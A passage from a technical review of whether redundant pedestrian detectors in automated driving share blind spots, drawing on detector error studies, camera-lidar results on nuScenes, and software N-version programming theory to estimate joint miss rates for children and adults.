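If a backbone pre-trained on image classification doesn't distinguish a dark coat from a shadow, every detector built on it starts with that weakness, although further training may correct it. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) conclude that models adapted from the same large pre-trained network can have substantially correlated errors, but they tested image and text classifiers, not detectors.

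The evidence for detectors is indirect. Theodoridis and colleagues gave Mask R-CNN two different backbones, one convolutional and one a transformer, and listed which COCO objects each version found. Each version found some objects that the other missed, though the convolutional version found more of these. Changing only the backbone therefore changed which objects the detector missed.

Miller and colleagues also changed the backbones in Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet and found almost no effect on the step at which the detectors lost objects. These two results are compatible, because detectors can lose different objects at the same step. The three backbones in that test are also closely related. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train two detectors on backbones with the same starting weights, repeat the training with separately trained backbones, and compare the error correlation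 in the two cases.

### Labelling rules and missing labels

Labels can cause a shared weakness. Training treats everything outside the annotated boxes as background, so if annotators overlook a pedestrian, the detector is penalised for finding that person. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) searched KITTI for pedestrians missing from the original annotations. One example was a person almost completely hidden by a car, whom the annotators had probably overlooked. Annotators are more likely to miss heavily occluded people, so every detector trained on the labels may learn to ignore them.

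The same labels can then hide the weakness during testing. Feifel and colleagues found pedestrians in CityPersons that the standard evaluation wrongly ignores, so a weakness shared by every detector could go unnoticed. The rules for drawing boxes also matter, as the results on hidden ankles suggested.

### Five ways to lose an object

Miller and colleagues recorded the candidate boxes and scores inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find the step at which each detector lost an object. Both detectors had the same type of backbone and were trained on the same COCO images, so this is an unusually clean comparison of a two-stage and a one-stage design. Faster R-CNN missed about 30% of the COCO test objects and RetinaNet about 33%. The table divides these misses by cause.

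| How the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal: no candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor: a good candidate box became a poor one | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Confusion with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Confusion with the background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Suppression of the correct box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The biggest difference comes from the first filter in Faster R-CNN. If none of the regions it passes on fits an object well, the detector misses that object. RetinaNet has no such filter and keeps so many candidate boxes that one nearly always fits. But its classifier has to reject almost all of these boxes as background, and it rejects many real objects too. RetinaNet lost about 25% of all objects to confusion with the background and 2% for lack of a well-fitting box, compared with about 17% and 6% for Faster R-CNN.

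Two detectors can miss the same pedestrian through different mechanisms. Suppose a child in a grey coat stands in front of a grey wall. Faster R-CNN might give the child's region too low a score to pass the filter, while RetinaNet might examine a well-placed box and classify it as background. Both would miss the child because of the low contrast, but at different steps. Miller and colleagues counted misses by mechanism for each detector separately, so we can't tell from their figures how often both missed the same object.

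In their other datasets, conditions often seem to matter more than design. In images from robots exploring underground spaces, confusion with the background accounted for 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. When a person turned objects around in front of an indoor robot, both detectors mainly confused the objects with other classes. In dark photographs, the share of misses due to suppression roughly doubled for both detectors, to about 13%. These figures cover many kinds of object, so the shares for people alone may differ.

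When a detector mistakes a person for another class of object, as with the mislabelled cane users, the braking system still receives a box, but it receives none if the detector mistakes the person for background. In Faster R-CNN, though, a region that fits the person has already passed the first filter by the time this background error occurs. Miller and colleagues suggest treating regions that score well at that filter but produce no final detection as a warning of a possible miss.

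### Why suppression loses people in crowds

Non-maximum suppression treats boxes that overlap heavily as duplicates, even when they show two different people. Suppose one pedestrian stands partly behind another, and their full-body boxes are each 41 pixels wide and 100 high, with centres 10 pixels apart horizontally. The boxes share 3,100 of the 5,100 pixels they cover together, which gives an IoU of 0.61. With the usual limit of 0.5, the detector deletes the lower-scoring box even though it is correct. That box usually belongs to the person behind, who is harder to see.

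For boxes of this size, suppression deletes one of the two people's boxes whenever their centres are less than about 14 pixels apart. Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep the second person's box in the example but also leave more duplicate boxes around single people. Full-body boxes make the problem worse, because a box around only the visible strip of the person behind might be 10 pixels wide and not overlap the other box at all. A labelling rule and a design choice can thus combine to cause a weakness that neither would cause alone.

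Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and most YOLO versions use this step, so they can share the weakness despite their other differences. DETR and its relatives avoid the step because they learn to mark each person only once. Their object queries exchange information through attention, so the model can learn to use a single query for each person without deleting boxes just because they overlap.

Adding a DETR-type detector therefore removes one common cause of misses in crowds. The second detector may still miss the hidden person, because DETR has to learn from examples when two overlapping bodies are two people, and the image may show little of the one behind. The benefit would probably be small on ordinary COCO scenes, where suppression caused only about 7% of the misses. Even that figure includes cases in which a badly placed box suppressed a better one around the same object.

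### Experiments with letters, digits and small photographs

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues found that training two classifiers of handwritten letters on separate images lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.71 to about 0.58, while changing the architecture left it at 0.71. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, separate training images lowered the correlation from about 0.74 to 0.65. The classifiers trained on separate images were also less accurate, averaging 90% instead of 91% on letters and 66% instead of 72% on photographs.

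This is weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter, because the change was only one extra layer. Li, Sarna and Lin compared models that differ much more, all trained on the same 2,000 images. On the same kind of small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler neural networks and methods based on decision trees. A sufficiently different design can therefore reduce the overlap, though this may not hold when accuracy is a priority, since these models learned from so few images.

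Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different errors. When one network gave a wrong answer, they penalized the other for assigning that answer a high probability. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. The strongest penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%, and a similar loss in pedestrian detectors would leave little benefit from having them miss different people.

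Changing the input had a larger effect. The researchers showed each of five networks a flat picture of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. With ordinary training, the networks' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw identical pictures of letters. The two tests also used different tasks, so the angle may not explain the whole difference. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation to 0.15, but four of the five networks then classified only 17% to 38% of the digits correctly.

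These models classify letters, digits and photographs, and none of them has to find a pedestrian in a street scene. The results suggest which changes are worth testing in pedestrian detectors, but the correlations don't apply to them.

### Errors that only one detector makes

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) looked for such errors in street scenes by varying one thing at a time in computer-generated images (*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*). The test objects were cars, not pedestrians. Each of 1,200 scenes contained two cars, each with a set position, angle, colour and type. They made nine images of every scene, so that a repeated failure was unlikely to come from a quirk of one image.

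In one scene, a version of Faster R-CNN mistook a black sports car partly hidden behind a green SUV for a boat, while YOLOv5x6 recognised the car. In another, YOLOv5x6 mistook a half-hidden sports car on a snowy street for a boat, while RT-DETR recognised it. Small changes to the first scene, such as changing the car's colour or hiding less of it, removed the Faster R-CNN error. In both scenes, the detector that failed confused the car with another class, which is one of the less common failure mechanisms in Miller and colleagues' COCO results.

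The detectors also shared a weakness with sports cars, which were the most difficult type for four of the five models in the main comparison and the second most difficult for the fifth. Detectors can thus have trouble with the same group and still fail on different members of it. These examples can't show how often that happens, because Boreiko and colleagues searched for scenes on which the detectors gave different results.

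### Direct measurements of overlapping errors

The newest measurements come from Nagao and Machida, who ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator and compared all 21 pairs. They counted an error whenever a detector missed an object or raised a false alarm. The table shows seven of the pairs. The last column gives the number of errors that both detectors made, divided by the number that at least one of them made.

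| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 63% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 27.5% | 56% |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 23.9% | 42% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 35% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 25.1% | 35% |
| RT-DETR and FCOS | 8.3% | 28.8% | 29% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 22% |

Nagao and Machida don't report error correlations, but their figures imply a minimum for each pair. Adding the first two columns gives the sum of the two detectors' error rates, which is 39.3% for FCOS and SSD, or an average of 19.6% each. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in at most 3.9% of cases, but both were wrong in 7.1%. Their correlation is therefore at least 0.20, the lowest minimum of the 21 pairs. The highest minimum is 0.72, for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n. So design made a large difference, but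 no pair had close to independent errors.

Design family explains only part of the pattern. SSD's weaknesses overlap with those of the YOLO models almost as much as the YOLO models' weaknesses overlap with one another, though SSD comes from a different family and has a different backbone. RetinaNet and FCOS overlap much less, even though they use the same type of backbone. SSD and the small YOLO models may overlap because they are relatively weak and miss the same small or distant objects. SSD and YOLOv8n scored lowest of the five detectors for which the study reports individual results.

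When two detectors miss the same people but one also raises many false alarms, the false alarms lower their measured overlap. The figures also combine all types of object, not just pedestrians. Nagao and Machida have each detector's output and the simulator's exact record of where every pedestrian stood, so they could recalculate the overlap for missed pedestrians alone.

The study also tested whether a second camera helps. With one camera, YOLOv8n made errors on 19.4% of objects. With a second camera 30 centimetres to the left, it made errors in both views on 15.5%. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR both made errors on 9.6% when run on the original image. In the digit experiment, by contrast, new viewpoints helped more than a new architecture. But two cameras so close together record nearly the same picture, and the same model processed both. The study also scored the second camera's boxes against the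 objects' positions in the first camera's view, which probably understates how much the second view can add.

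## Do camera and lidar detectors fail on the same pedestrians?

A camera and a lidar measure different things, so their detectors should share fewer weaknesses than two camera detectors do. Given how the sensors work, both should have trouble with small, distant and half-hidden people, but darkness should hurt only the camera. Published results loosely fit these expectations, but none of the studies below counts the pedestrians that both sensors missed, so the overlap remains an inference. In the digit experiment described earlier, changing the viewpoint made errors less correlated, but that experiment did not involve lidar.

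### Light and geometry

A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. At night, a pedestrian may reflect too little of it to stand out from the road. In the study by Li and colleagues, ALFNet missed far more adults at night than by day. A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should barely affect it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), describes lidar as independent of ambient light, although fog, rain, dirt and very absorptive surfaces weaken it.

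Distance reduces the detail both sensors capture. When a person is twice as far away, they cover a quarter as many pixels in the camera image, and about a quarter as many laser pulses hit them. Suppose the child behind the van is 1.1 metres tall and 22 metres away. A camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels would show the whole child 60 pixels high and the visible half 30 pixels high. A lidar with 32 beams spread evenly over 40 degrees would capture much less detail. Its beams are about 1.3 degrees apart and the whole child spans 2.9 degrees, so two or three beams would hit the whole child, and only one or two would hit the visible half.

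The van hides the child's legs from both sensors, although a lidar on the roof may see slightly more over the bonnet than a camera behind the windscreen.

The table sorts the main attributes by these effects. Its last column is an inference from physics.

| Attribute | Effect on a camera | Effect on a lidar | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dark | less light and contrast | almost none | small |
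| Dark clothing | low contrast against a dark background | weaker returns from some fabrics | partial |
| Reflective clothing at night | can break up the body's outline | stronger returns | small |
| Short or far away | fewer pixels | fewer points | large |
| Half hidden | part of the body missing | part of the body missing | large |

### Dark clothing

Clothing scatters laser light in all directions, and only a small part of it returns to the sensor. In *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Arora, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) recorded 17 people working beside a robot arm, half the time in high-visibility jackets. Black was the most common clothing colour. Dark clothes left holes in the lidar data, and in one case only the reflective vest returned any points. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) describes clothes as ideal for lidar because they scatter the light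 evenly and absorb little of it, but this is too optimistic for some dark fabrics.

The earlier paper *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) compared targets of eight colours about 2.4 metres from two lidars. Most colours returned light of similar intensity, but dark surfaces differed from the rest. The measured distance to the black target was only about two centimetres too short, which doesn't matter for braking.

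At 2.4 metres, though, even a dark surface returns plenty of light. For a surface wider than the laser beam, the strength of the return is roughly

signal ∝ reflectance / distance²,

so dark clothing matters more the further away a person is. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) reports that a lidar could detect a person up to 64 metres away. If the weakest detectable signal stays the same, clothing that reflects a quarter as much light halves that range to 32 metres. To vanish at 22 metres, the braking distance in the van example, a person would have to reflect less than about an eighth as much light as the person in that test. A detector needs more than one point to recognise somebody, so it would probably lose a darkly dressed person sooner than this.

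Dark clothing may therefore be a shared weakness at night, mainly at longer range. The overlap also depends on the fabric. Automotive lidars mostly use near-infrared light, which a coat that looks black on camera can reflect well. Weak returns don't always lead to a miss, so these measurements don't show whether a lidar detector misses people in dark clothing more often than people in light clothing.

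### Reflective clothing at night

Reflective clothing may have opposite effects on cameras and lidar. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tested three 2023 cars at night. Each car drove at 40 km/h toward an adult mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black clothing, black with a reflective running jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. The light level at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux.

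Over 167 trials, the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2%. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed when the mannequin wore reflective strips. The CR-V also never slowed for the jacket, but without street lighting, the CX-5 lost 53% of its speed before impact when the mannequin wore the jacket and 30% when it wore only black. The Forester stopped in time in every trial but one, when the mannequin wore the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black clothing may look like separate segments instead of a human body.

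The exact percentages are uncertain because each combination of lighting, clothing and crossing direction had at most three trials. The finding that two cars never responded to the strips is more reliable, because it held at all three light levels.

All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, but Kidd and Spivey don't say which two. The 2019 Forester used only cameras, whereas the 2020 CR-V also had radar. If the 2023 models kept these arrangements, the Forester did far better without radar than the CR-V and CX-5 did with it. Thin strips should hardly change the radar echo from a body, so the CX-5's failure to brake for them would suggest that its braking depended on the camera recognising a person. In such a system, an extra sensor offers little protection when the camera fails.

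IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes an earlier test of eight small SUVs in the dark. The cars used one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone, and no type of system was clearly better. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to how well a car detects people at night.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, extended the question to the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear, which combines reflective strips with fluorescent fabric. The tests used a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. The clothing did not worsen the cars' performance by day. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance in some cars to a complete loss of detection in others, so not all camera-based systems share this weakness either.

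Neither clothing test mentions lidar. Reflective material returns a strong signal to a lidar, and the lidar in the 2021 range test could detect a stop sign at about 114 metres, compared with 64 for a person. A lidar might therefore detect a road worker whom a camera system misses. But if the rest of the clothing is dark, the lidar may pick up only a bright patch, as happened with the vest in the robot workspace. A detector trained on whole bodies might not recognise that patch as a person.

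### Children, pushchairs and construction workers

The nuScenes dataset allows a more direct comparison because it includes data from both sensors and labels several types of pedestrian. Researchers usually merge these types into one category, which consists mostly of adults. Ma, Peri and colleagues kept them separate in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023) and trained detectors on 18 object categories. The table gives the AP for four of these categories, averaged over the dataset's distance limits for counting a detection as correct, which range from 0.5 to 4 metres.

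| Detector | Sensors | Adults | Construction workers | Pushchairs | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | camera | 50.3 | 21.5 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 86.9 | 25.3 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| CMT | both, in one model | 87.7 | 34.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| DeepInteraction | both, in one model | 85.9 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 6.0 |
| CenterPoint with Co-DINO | lidar and camera detectors, combined afterwards | 89.2 | 63.9 | 45.4 | 32.1 |

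Judged by AP, the camera and lidar detectors both fail almost completely on children. But AP also penalises wrong labels, as it did for the cane users, so CenterPoint may have found many children and labelled them as adults. BEVFormer, the camera detector, must also estimate distance from images, so it can recognise an adult and still score a miss by placing the box five metres too far away.

The lidar detector, CenterPoint, often finds people but mislabels them. Its average recall was 95.5% when any pedestrian label counted as correct. Ma and colleagues also combined CenterPoint's boxes with perfect two-dimensional boxes and labels from the human annotations. This raised the average AP for the six rarest categories, which include children, pushchairs and police officers, from 4.3 to 73.6. Their method never adds three-dimensional boxes of its own, so CenterPoint must already have boxed most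 of these objects.

The same reasoning limits how many children CenterPoint could have missed. AP can't exceed the share of objects found, and the combination with Co-DINO, a camera detector related to DETR, scores 32.1 on children. CenterPoint therefore had boxes on at least about 32% of them, and its miss rate for children could be anywhere from almost zero to about 68%. The overall recall of 95.5% doesn't narrow this range much. The dataset has more than 50,000 annotations of adults and fewer than 5,000 of children, so even a high miss rate for children would barely lower overall recall.

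Ma and colleagues introduce a more lenient score meant to give partial credit for confusing a child with an adult. CenterPoint still gets only 0.1 for children. But as they define it, the score is lenient only when a detector puts a "child" box around an adult. It gives no credit for an "adult" box around a child, so the 0.1 doesn't show that CenterPoint failed to find the children.

Detectors probably struggle to label children correctly more because they were trained on too few examples than because children are hard to sense. Ma and colleagues point out that children return few lidar points and that a child close to a camera can look like an adult further away, but CenterPoint scored only 1.5 even on the half of the children with the most points. It averaged 30.2 on the rare categories of another dataset, Argoverse 2, while an earlier version averaged 3.5 on those of nuScenes. The researchers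 attribute this difference to the larger number of examples in Argoverse 2. A shortage of examples in a shared dataset can thus give a camera model and a lidar model the same weakness, even though they process different signals.

### Distance and occlusion in the same dataset

Mislabelling affects adults much less, so their scores better show how distance affects detection. CenterPoint's AP for adults fell from 87.4 within 30 metres to 57.8 beyond. When it was combined with Co-DINO, AP fell from 90.2 to 63.9. Adding camera detections therefore recovered little of what the lidar detector lost with distance. For children, the combination scored 37.0 within 30 metres and 1.5 beyond, but wrong labels may explain part of that drop.

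Ma and colleagues report recall at different levels of occlusion, averaged over all object types. The lidar detector CenterPoint missed 15.9% of objects that were at most 40% visible, compared with 3.8% of those that were at least 80% visible. CMT, which processes camera and lidar data in one model, missed almost the same proportions, 15.7% and 3.9%. This is indirect evidence of a shared weakness, because CMT should have found more of the mostly hidden objects if cameras could easily reveal the ones that lidar misses. However, CMT can output at most 300 boxes per scene, which limits its recall for reasons unrelated to occlusion.

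### Counting joint misses

None of these results shows how often a camera detector finds the pedestrians a lidar detector misses. The list of disagreements in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* comes closer, but it leaves out pedestrians that both detectors miss.

Ma and colleagues have released their code and models, so researchers could count the pedestrians that both detectors miss. They would run CenterPoint and Co-DINO on the same nuScenes scenes and record which children, construction workers and half-hidden adults each one missed, counting a detection as a hit whichever pedestrian label it had. They would also need to set both detectors' thresholds to produce a realistic number of false alarms.

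Even this count would probably be too low, because nuScenes annotates people only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on them. Someone whose dark coat returns no laser light and who gives no radar echo would not be annotated, so missing them would not count as an error for any detector.

So far, the evidence for shared weaknesses is strongest for distance and occlusion, which lower results for both cameras and lidar. Developers therefore have good reason not to assume that the two sensors' errors are independent when people are far away or partly hidden. The lidar results don't establish that lidar misses children more often than adults, so any claim that both sensors miss the same children would have to be inferred from children's size.

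### Conditions that affect both sensors

Bright light in the surroundings can also make camera and lidar fail together. A low sun or an oncoming car's headlights can overexpose a camera image. The same light can overwhelm a lidar's receiver, which shortens its range and leaves fewer points. Lidar works well in the dark because it supplies its own light, but this doesn't protect it from glare.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues simulated sensor faults on Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system. They ran each scenario with and without a fault and counted a safety violation only if the car drove safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, running a red light, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination. In 100 scenarios, overexposing the camera alone caused an average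 of 28 violations, and strong light on the lidar alone caused 66. Tian and colleagues found that violations became significantly more frequent when the light struck both sensors, because neither could make up for what the other had lost.

These counts don't measure how often such failures happen on the road, because a search program adjusted each fault to make violations more likely. They also don't show how many pedestrians the system missed. In a physical test, the researchers shone a bright torch at a real car running Apollo and reproduced 92% of the selected violations on average. This confirms that strong light can disrupt both sensors on a real car. For safety, the researchers used cardboard boxes in place of pedestrians and other road users, so the test can't show whether the light makes the car miss people of a particular age or in particular clothes.

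Possenti and colleagues list many other causes that camera and lidar failures can share. Fog lowers the contrast of camera images and scatters laser pulses, while rain, mud or ice can cover both a lens and a lidar window. They sort faults into five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic", which covers failures that emerge when several causes interact. Their software can add 41 camera faults, 27 lidar faults and 26 radar faults to recorded data, at four levels of severity. Their published examples show the damaged sensor readings but don't measure missed pedestrians, though others could use the software to do so.

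Rare conditions can account for a large share of the pedestrians that both detectors miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera and lidar detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians in normal conditions. In strong glare, which affects 2% of pedestrians, the camera detector misses 50% and the lidar detector 40%. Even if their misses are unrelated within each condition, both detectors miss 0.645% of all pedestrians, almost twice the 0.34% expected if their misses were independent overall. About 62% of these joint misses occur in glare.

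Glare and fog may not widen the gap between groups, because they affect everyone in the scene, as the simulated fog did in the DETR test.

### Separate channels and fused detections

How much a second sensor helps also depends on how the car combines the two results. Suppose a camera detector misses 20% of people, a lidar detector misses 10%, and their misses are unrelated. If the car brakes when either detector finds a person, it misses 2%. If it requires both, it misses 28%, which is worse than either detector alone, but it also avoids many false alarms.

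The simpler of Ma and colleagues' two methods works in this second way. It deletes every lidar detection that has no camera detection nearby, so it also deletes correct lidar detections of objects the camera detector misses. The filtering improved AP because CenterPoint produces many false alarms for rare categories, but it would be a poor design for redundancy.

Their main method, which produced the last row of the table above, is less strict with lidar. It keeps a lidar box that has no camera match but multiplies its score by 0.4. If the camera detector missed a child whose lidar score was 0.7, that score would drop to 0.28, below a typical threshold. The method discards camera boxes that have no lidar match. The researchers justify this by the lidar detector's high recall, but in two of their examples the lidar detector missed heavily hidden cars that the camera detector had found, so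 the combined system missed them too. The same rule would discard a half-hidden child whom only the camera detector had found.

When both detectors find the same object and agree on its label, the method combines their scores as

combined score ∝ camera score × lidar score / prior,

where the prior is the assumed probability of that label before either sensor is considered. The formula assumes that the two scores are conditionally independent given the label. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this need not hold exactly. Suppose a van hides half of a child, so that both detectors give a score of only 0.3. With a prior of 0.5, the combined probability falls to 0.16. The formula treats the low scores as two separate pieces of evidence against a child, although both have the same cause, the van.

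End-to-end models such as CMT produce no separate camera or lidar result for the car to use if one sensor fails. Apollo runs a separate model for each sensor before combining the results, but a fault in one sensor can still cause failures. In the fault tests, turning the camera slightly out of position caused an average of 0.6 violations in 100 scenarios, whereas doing the same to the lidar caused 95. The camera evidently couldn't compensate for the misaligned lidar, even though it had its own model and an undamaged image.

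Better overall scores can mask this kind of dependence. Adding the camera detector Co-DINO to CenterPoint raised the average AP over all categories from 40.4 to 57.0, mainly through better labels and fewer false alarms. But average recall, the measure that matters most for a backup, fell slightly at every level of visibility, including from 84.1% to 83.2% for the most heavily hidden objects.

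## How much protection do redundant detectors give when they share a weakness?

When either of two detectors can trigger the brakes and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. A second detector that misses 10% of people would then catch 90% of those the first one misses. Shared weaknesses make the joint miss rate higher. Much of the theory about the size of this increase comes from software engineering in the 1980s. Duplicate hardware parts help because they tend to wear out at different times, but two copies of a program make the same error on the same input. Engineers therefore had separate teams write different programs for the same task, and assumed that the programs would fail independently.

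### When some cases are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such programs fail together more often than the product predicts, even if the teams have no influence on one another. Their argument works for pedestrian detectors too. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of pedestrian x, meaning the share of all the detectors a developer might train that would miss this person. If the developer picks two of these detectors at random, both miss x with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all pedestrians. Since the variance of θ is the average of θ² minus the square of the average,

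joint miss rate = average(θ²) = (average θ)² + variance(θ)

The first term is the product we would expect if the detectors were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every pedestrian is equally hard to detect.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, which raises the chance of tails for the other coin. Similarly, if one detector misses a pedestrian, that person is probably hard to detect, so a second detector is more likely to miss them too.

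The excess can be far larger when most cases are easy and a few are very hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while each of the others causes 10% to 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. When the first program fails, the second also fails 64% of the time.

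These results are averages over all possible pairs of detectors, so a particular pair can do better or worse. The model assumes that the developer picks the two detectors independently. If both start from the same pre-trained backbone, they may share more errors than difficulty alone explains.

### When detectors find different cases hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same pool, so the same cases tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams develop with different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

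joint miss rate = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera detector misses 5% of people in bright sun and 25% at night, while a lidar detector misses 15% in bright sun and 5% at night. If half the people appear in each condition, the camera detector misses 15% overall and the lidar detector misses 10%, and the product of these rates is 1.5%. But if the misses are unrelated within each condition, both detectors miss the same person only 1.0% of the time.

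Distance could easily cancel this advantage. If half the people in each condition are far away, and each detector misses nine times as many far people as near ones, the joint miss rate rises to 1.64%, even though each detector's average miss rate stays the same. Because lighting lowers the covariance between the detectors' misses while distance raises it, knowing that two sensors work differently isn't enough to tell whether the covariance is positive or negative.

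Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of experimental data, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that using different sensors makes physical failures less likely to coincide but doesn't make design faults in the processing independent. The nuScenes training data creates a similar problem for both camera and lidar models because it includes few children.

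Different designs still have an advantage over similar ones. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, the average of θ_A × θ_B is at most the midpoint of the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair therefore does at least as well as a pair from A and a pair from B do on average. It can do worse than the better of those two pairs if one method is much less reliable than the other.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

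Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

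Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened on 1,255 inputs, far too many to be chance. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs offered no protection. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on, though the two were written at different universities. By chance alone, they would be expected to share fewer than one failure. Many other pairs never failed on the same input.

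About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers to the same mistakes.

Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three versions failed, on average, about a tenth as often as a single version. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

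Knight and Leveson note that their result may not extend to other programs, since they used only one fairly small task. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same task, with AI coding agents instead of students. According to Shape of Code, the agents wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which more than one failed would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424.

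None of these programs had to find people in images, so the size of the excess can't be applied to pedestrian detectors. But the experiments show that programs developed separately don't necessarily fail independently.

Rerunning the same program on a slightly different input doesn't reliably help either. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test in which Ammann and Knight did this with programs from the original experiment after they failed. The programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. A detector's chance of finding a missed pedestrian in the next video frame may vary just as widely.

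### What a pair of detectors does for children and adults

The miss rates Li and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN and YOLOX let us estimate how protection differs by age. The last row of the table assumes that, within each age group, one detector's misses are independent of the other's.

| | Children | Adults | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 591 | 19,524 | 20,115 |
| Missed by Faster R-CNN | 26.06% | 5.24% | 5.85% |
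| Missed by YOLOX | 42.47% | 12.64% | 13.52% |
| Missed by both (estimate) | 11.07% | 0.66% | 0.97% |

Together the detectors miss children about 17 times as often as adults, because their separate child-to-adult miss ratios of 5.0 and 3.4 multiply. The gap between the two groups' miss rates shrinks to 10.4 percentage points, half the gap for Faster R-CNN alone. Adding YOLOX reduces misses by a factor of 7.9 for adults but only 2.4 for children.

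The detectors' shared weakness with children barely shows in the overall figures. If the detectors' misses were independent, both would miss 0.79% of people, the product of their overall miss rates. The estimated joint miss rate is 0.97%, only about 22% higher. A developer who looked only at these figures might treat the detectors as independent and underestimate the risk to children by a factor of 14. Children make up 3% of the sample but about a third of the people whom both detectors miss.

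The covariance formula explains why the overall figure changes so little. With two groups, if c is the share of children,

covariance = c × (1 − c) × gap_A × gap_B

Here the age gaps are 0.208 and 0.298, but c is only 0.029, so the covariance is 0.0018. The overall error correlation is 0.02. A small group can therefore be poorly protected without producing much correlation.

The joint miss rate also depends on where the car drives. On a street outside a school where half the pedestrians are children, the same two detectors would both miss 5.9% of pedestrians, six times the rate in the sample. An average from ordinary streets would greatly understate the joint miss rate there.

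Littlewood and colleagues derive the same kind of sum over groups and suggest that regulators use it to limit what a developer may claim. They expect failures to be correlated within each group as well, so the true joint failure rate is probably higher than this sum. Among children, for example, both detectors may have trouble with those who are far away or partly hidden. The next table shows how the estimate changes if errors are positively correlated within each age group.

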